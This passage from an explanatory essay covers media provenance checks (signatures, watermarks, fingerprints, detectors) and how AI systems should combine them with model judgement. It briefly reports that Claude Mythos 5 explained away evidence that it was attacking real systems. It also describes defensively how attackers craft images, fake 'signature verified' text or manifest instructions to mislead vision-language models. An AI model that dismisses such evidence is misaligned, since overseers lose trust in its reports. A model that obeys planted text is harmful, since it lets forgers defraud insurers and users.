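Suppose that each detector still flags 95% of fakes and 5% of genuine pictures, but that both flag the same 90% of fakes and 4% of genuine pictures. A fake is then 22.5 times as likely as a genuine picture to set off both alarms. In the example with a million inputs, 3.5% of the joint alarms would be right if the detectors were independent, but only 0.22% are right with these overlapping errors, so the second detector adds almost nothing.

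An operator can measure the overlap by running both detectors on the same files and counting how often they agree. The count is valid only for the kinds of files in the test. An attacker can also increase the overlap, since an image altered to fool one model often fools others. Asking the same VLM three times doesn't produce three independent answers, and a VLM that has seen a detector's score may repeat it.

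### Microsoft's 60 combinations

Young and colleagues examined a system in which the developer deliberately links three kinds of evidence. For each picture, an image generator in a secure data centre signs a C2PA manifest, embeds an invisible watermark and stores a fingerprint. Either the watermark or the fingerprint can be used to find a stored copy of the manifest.

A fingerprint, also called a soft hash, is a short code that describes a picture's rough appearance. One simple method divides the picture into squares and records a 1 for each square that is brighter than average and a 0 for each that isn't. If four squares have brightness values of 200, 180, 60 and 40, the average is 120 and the fingerprint is 1100. Compression might change the values to 198, 183, 61 and 42, but the fingerprint would stay the same. An unrelated picture of a bright sky above a dark field would also have the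 fingerprint 1100. Practical methods use much more detail, and some use wave patterns or neural networks, but two different pictures can still share a fingerprint.

The researchers listed 60 combinations of results that a validator could get from the three checks, including results caused by attacks and by technical faults. They then rated how confidently the validator could report a picture's origin.

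| Confidence | Combinations | What the validator found |
|---|---|---|
| High | 16 | A valid manifest in the file, with a matching hash |
| High | 4 | No matching manifest in the file, but a watermark that leads to a stored one that matches |
| Low | 10 | A watermark that leads to a stored manifest, but a file that doesn't match it |
| Lowest | 18 | A known fingerprint, without a usable manifest or watermark |
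| None | 12 | Nothing usable |

All 20 high-confidence combinations depend on an exact match between the file and a signed manifest. If the manifest in the file is valid, an unreadable watermark or a mismatched fingerprint doesn't change the result. The watermark matters when someone has removed or replaced the manifest, but it restores high confidence only if the rest of the file is unchanged. If a website removes the manifest and recompresses the picture, the watermark may still lead to the right record, but the hash won't match.

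The 60 combinations aren't equally common, so the 20 that can reach high confidence may not cover a third of pictures. Young and colleagues expect most files to have no usable evidence of any of the three kinds until C2PA spreads.

Fingerprints never give high confidence alone, and storing them for every frame of a video is expensive. A developer who adopts a better fingerprinting method may also be unable to convert the old database. But fingerprints work well for finding ordinary copies, and companies use them to search for known illegal images and copyrighted videos. They can also expose a forged watermark, because if someone copies a watermark into another picture, the fingerprint on record won't match that picture. Microsoft lists fraud prevention among the uses of all three methods. An insurer, for example, could use fingerprints to notice that a customer's photo of a dented car appeared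 in someone else's earlier claim.

Hany Farid, a digital forensics researcher at Berkeley who didn't take part in the study, thinks industry-wide adoption would make it "significantly harder" to deceive the public, although skilled attackers could still succeed. The Decoder's *Microsoft's research argues AI media authentication doesn't work reliably* quotes him and reports that Microsoft has made no binding commitment to follow its own recommendations.

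### Reversal attacks

Correct records can still mislead people. Young and colleagues use the term "reversal attacks" for attempts to make genuine media look synthetic or synthetic media look genuine. For example, someone who wants to discredit a real photograph of a flooded street could open it in an AI editing program and erase a floating bottle. The program correctly signs a statement that AI modified part of the picture. A website that shortens this statement to the label "AI-generated" then leads people to doubt the flood.

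No one has forged anything here, so stronger cryptography wouldn't help. The label shows whether an AI tool changed the file, but viewers use it to judge whether the scene is real. It is becoming a less reliable guide to that as phones apply AI touch-ups without telling the user. Young and colleagues recommend showing which region the tool edited and, where possible, a small copy of the original. An AI system needs the same details, because a model given only a field that reads "AI: yes" is likely to make the same mistake as the website's visitors.

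An attacker can make a generated picture look genuine by removing its manifest and watermark, taking a screenshot, and signing the screenshot as a camera original with a stolen certificate. A validator can catch this only if someone has reported the theft and the validator's information is up to date. A simpler trick is to change the date in a photograph's unsigned metadata so that an old disaster appears to be happening now. This trick fails if the validator ignores unsigned metadata.

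Young and colleagues therefore suggest that public tools show only high-confidence results and leave the weaker ones to forensic investigators, who can combine them with other evidence. The drawback is that such a tool will show no result for most pictures.

### What the marking laws require

New laws should increase the number of marked files. Young and colleagues described the rules as they stood in January 2026, when California was still amending its law. From August 2026, the EU's AI Act requires providers of generative AI to mark synthetic images, video, audio and text in a machine-readable way, as far as technically feasible. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of global revenue, whichever is higher.

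California's AI Transparency Act applies in stages:

- **From August 2026**, providers of generative AI must embed a hidden disclosure in their output, offer users a visible one, and supply a public detection tool.
- **From January 2027**, large platforms must look for standard provenance data in the content they distribute, keep the data where feasible, and show users what it reveals about AI generation or camera capture.
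- **From January 2028**, makers of cameras and recorders for sale in California must give users the option of including provenance data.

The camera rule could raise the share of genuine photographs with signatures, but that share may stay far below 95% because the rule only requires cameras to offer signing as an option. A missing signature would then remain weak evidence that a photograph is fake. The rules for AI providers won't stop forgers from using open-source generators that leave no mark.

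Young and colleagues also warn that the platform rule could backfire. The rule refers to data that follow any widely adopted specification, which may include ordinary photo metadata that anyone can edit. Platforms might then show users false dates and places as if they were reliable.

### Leaving verification to other systems

One option is to keep the model out of judging its own inputs. In their essay on Schneier on Security, Schneier and Ottenheimer argue that the tools for building systems with integrity already exist, and that designers have to treat integrity as the core principle instead of an afterthought. They point out that people sometimes notice corrupted data, while an autonomous system may miss the warning signs and make the damage much worse. Checking a signature also has an advantage over asking a model, because no wording or pattern in the picture can make the validator accept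 an invalid signature.

The most serious objection is that some people cannot sign what they record. Someone may film an atrocity on an old phone, or in a place where the authorities have cut off the internet. Young and colleagues cite *Tomorrow's Great Digital Divide*, an article in which the human rights organisation WITNESS warns of a divide between content with provenance and content without it. If AI systems trusted only signed media, a government press office with modern cameras would have an advantage over the witnesses who contradict it.

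WITNESS isn't opposed to signing. Gregory recalls that he and his colleagues began building tools for trustworthy capture about fifteen years ago, partly because people were dismissing real footage from Syria as fake. He praises Apple's design because it doesn't tie trust in a picture to the photographer's identity or require location data. Young and colleagues want secure capture to be widely available, including where internet access is unreliable.

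Defenders of outside verification can therefore reply that signing should become cheaper, anonymous and available offline, and that until then systems should treat a missing signature as neutral. A factor of 1.05 supports that treatment, since it is close to no evidence. But someone or something still has to assess whether an unsigned video is genuine, and for now the same is true of most inputs.

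### Letting the model judge

A model can assess any input, signed or not, and can use context that a validator ignores. If a customer describes a collision on the left side of the car but the photograph shows a dent on the right, the claim should be questioned even if the photograph's signature is valid. The best models' judgement of pixels has also become a useful signal on some tests. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol's results on portraits correspond to a likelihood ratio of 58.

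That ratio comes from pictures that nobody had altered to fool the model. An attacker who controls the picture can choose one that the model misjudges, and the ratio for such pictures could be below 1. A thousand copies of the model might also all make the same mistake, which a thousand insurance clerks wouldn't. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, gives a related reason for caution: a model's errors can compound or repeat across many conversations.

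People who favour relying on the model can argue that human judges are also fallible, and that unsigned files will keep arriving whether or not anyone assesses them. These are good reasons to use the model's opinion as evidence, but they don't justify releasing a payment based on that opinion alone, because an attacker who finds one successful forgery can send it repeatedly.

### Dividing the work

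The third position divides the work between outside tools and the model according to what each does best. The tools establish where a file came from and whether anyone has changed it since. The model assesses whether the content is plausible, what remains uncertain and what to do next.

Anthropic's constitution fits this arrangement, though it covers all kinds of input, not just media. It says Claude can reasonably trust the output of a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should be sceptical of unreliable websites. It also tells Claude to treat instructions inside documents, search results and tool outputs as information, not as commands. If an email contains an order, Claude should take that fact into account when acting on the guidance of the people it works for. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution*, a commentary, treats such rules about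 untrusted sources as important enough to belong in the constitution itself.

Existing assistants only partly divide the work of checking files between the model and separate tools. The Gemini app has a tool that looks for Google's watermark, but ChatGPT wrongly told a reporter that a video had no signed record. An operator can avoid that kind of error by having ordinary software validate every file on arrival, instead of leaving the model to decide whether to check.

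Divided responsibility can leave gaps. The photographed monitor with the flooded street, for example, would pass both the signature check and the model's plausibility check, because neither looks for a screen. The designer can reduce this risk by assigning each of the four questions about an input to a particular check:

| Question | Who or what can answer it |
|---|---|
| Is the data unchanged? | Hash and signature |
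| Did a real sensor record it? | Attestation or a key in the sensor |
| Was the scene what it appears to be? | Depth data, a second sensor, a live challenge or independent records |
| Does the model perceive what a person would? | A person, or a check that the same alteration is unlikely to fool |

If the system has no check for one of the questions, it can record that question as unanswered and restrict what the model may do. For instance, an insurer without depth data could require a live call for large claims even when the signature is valid.

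The model may also receive a correct result and explain it away, as Claude Mythos 5 did with evidence that it was attacking real systems. The remedy is to enforce the most important limits in software that the model can't override. The model could then ask for another check or refuse a payment, but it couldn't approve one that the rules forbid. A rigid rule will sometimes block an honest customer whose picture lost its signature in transit. Sending such cases to a person is slower but fairer than rejecting them.

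With those limits in place, dividing the work between outside verification and the model is the best supported of the three positions. Outside verification alone leaves most files unassessed, and relying on the model alone gives an attacker too much control over the result.

### Protecting the verdict

A correct verdict is useless if an attacker can change it before anyone acts on it. Young and colleagues warn that malicious software on a computer can intercept a validator's answer and replace it. Someone who tampers with a validator that they use only to check their own files fools only themselves. But if an insurer accepts a verdict from a customer's phone, the customer can fake it, so the insurer has to validate the file on its own servers.

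An attacker can also put a fake verdict in the picture. Young and colleagues mention that people can paste the Content Credentials icon onto an image to suggest it has a signed record. A VLM might also read the words "signature verified" in the corner of a photograph and treat them as the result of a real check. The real verdict therefore needs a separate channel that the file's contents can't alter.

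Software can protect that channel with a message authentication code, as some cars do for camera data. The code should cover the validator's result, the file's hash and the time. Including the hash prevents an attacker from attaching a genuine photograph's result to a forged photograph. Including the time lets the software reject a result from before a certificate was revoked. Ordinary software has to check the code, because a language model can't reliably verify it by reading it.

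The manifest can contain text chosen by its signer, including an instruction to the model. A safer design gives the model only a few fixed fields, such as "valid", the signer's name from the trust list, and the edited region.

The system should also distinguish "no signature found" from "not checked". Several of Microsoft's 60 combinations involve a validator that couldn't reach a database. Young and colleagues note that an attacker might overload a validation service just before a time-sensitive disinformation campaign. If the system treats a timeout as a clean result, it could then accept even a poor forgery.

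### Acting under doubt

How much certainty a system needs depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a video call costs an insurer $20 and exposes nearly every forgery. If *p* is the probability that a claim's photograph is forged and *L* is the amount claimed, the call is worth making when

*p* × *L* > $20

At a probability of 1%, that means claims above $2,000. If a detector with a likelihood ratio of 19 flags the photograph, the probability rises to 16% and the threshold falls to about $124. Whether an alarm justifies a call therefore depends on the claim.

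| Response | When it fits | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Proceed | A mistake would be cheap and easy to undo | Describing a holiday photograph |
| Ask | A person or another check can resolve the doubt at a reasonable cost | Requesting a video call before paying for a repair |
| Limit the action | Waiting would do harm, but a smaller step is safe | Paying for a tow truck now and the repair later |
| Stop | A mistake would be severe or permanent, and waiting is safe | Refusing to transfer savings because of a voice message |

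Asking for confirmation works only if the answer comes from a source the attacker doesn't control. If someone leaves a voice message requesting a transfer, calling the number in the message may reach the forger, so the system should call a number already on file.

Stopping isn't always the cautious choice. If a car on a motorway detects that its camera may be unreliable, it shouldn't simply brake to a halt in its lane. It can slow down, rely more on its other sensors, and look for a safe place to stop.

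An agent can also ask too often. Anthropic's *Trustworthy agents* says that an agent that stops at every possible question gives up most of the autonomy that makes it useful. Anthropic trains Claude on ambiguous situations and rewards it for pausing instead of assuming. Permissions can also limit the damage from a forged input. According to Anthropic's *Our framework for developing safe and trustworthy agents*, its programming agent Claude Code can read files without asking by default, but needs a person's approval before it changes any code. Under this rule, a forged input can mislead the agent's analysis without immediately changing the code.

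An attacker may also want the system to overreact. Anthropic's constitution describes a model that finds apparent evidence of a huge fraud by the company it is working for. The evidence could be real, or someone could have planted it to provoke a harmful intervention, and the constitution says such deception can be hard to detect from within a single conversation. It therefore says Claude should prefer raising concerns, asking for clarification or declining to continue over drastic independent action. Claude should also raise concerns before starting a task if possible, because a half-finished task can do more harm than one never started.

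The same principle complicates the constitution's rule that Claude can be less wary of unverified requests for more caution. Following a fake request to avoid swearing does almost no harm, but following a false warning that a witness's video is synthetic could lead Claude to reject real evidence, which is the aim of a reversal attack.

Attackers can read published rules and adapt to them. *Open Problems With Claude’s Constitution* argues that a decision procedure has to work even if users largely know what it is. An insurer that makes video calls only for claims above $2,000 will attract forged claims for $1,900. The insurer can make this riskier by also calling a random share of customers with smaller claims.
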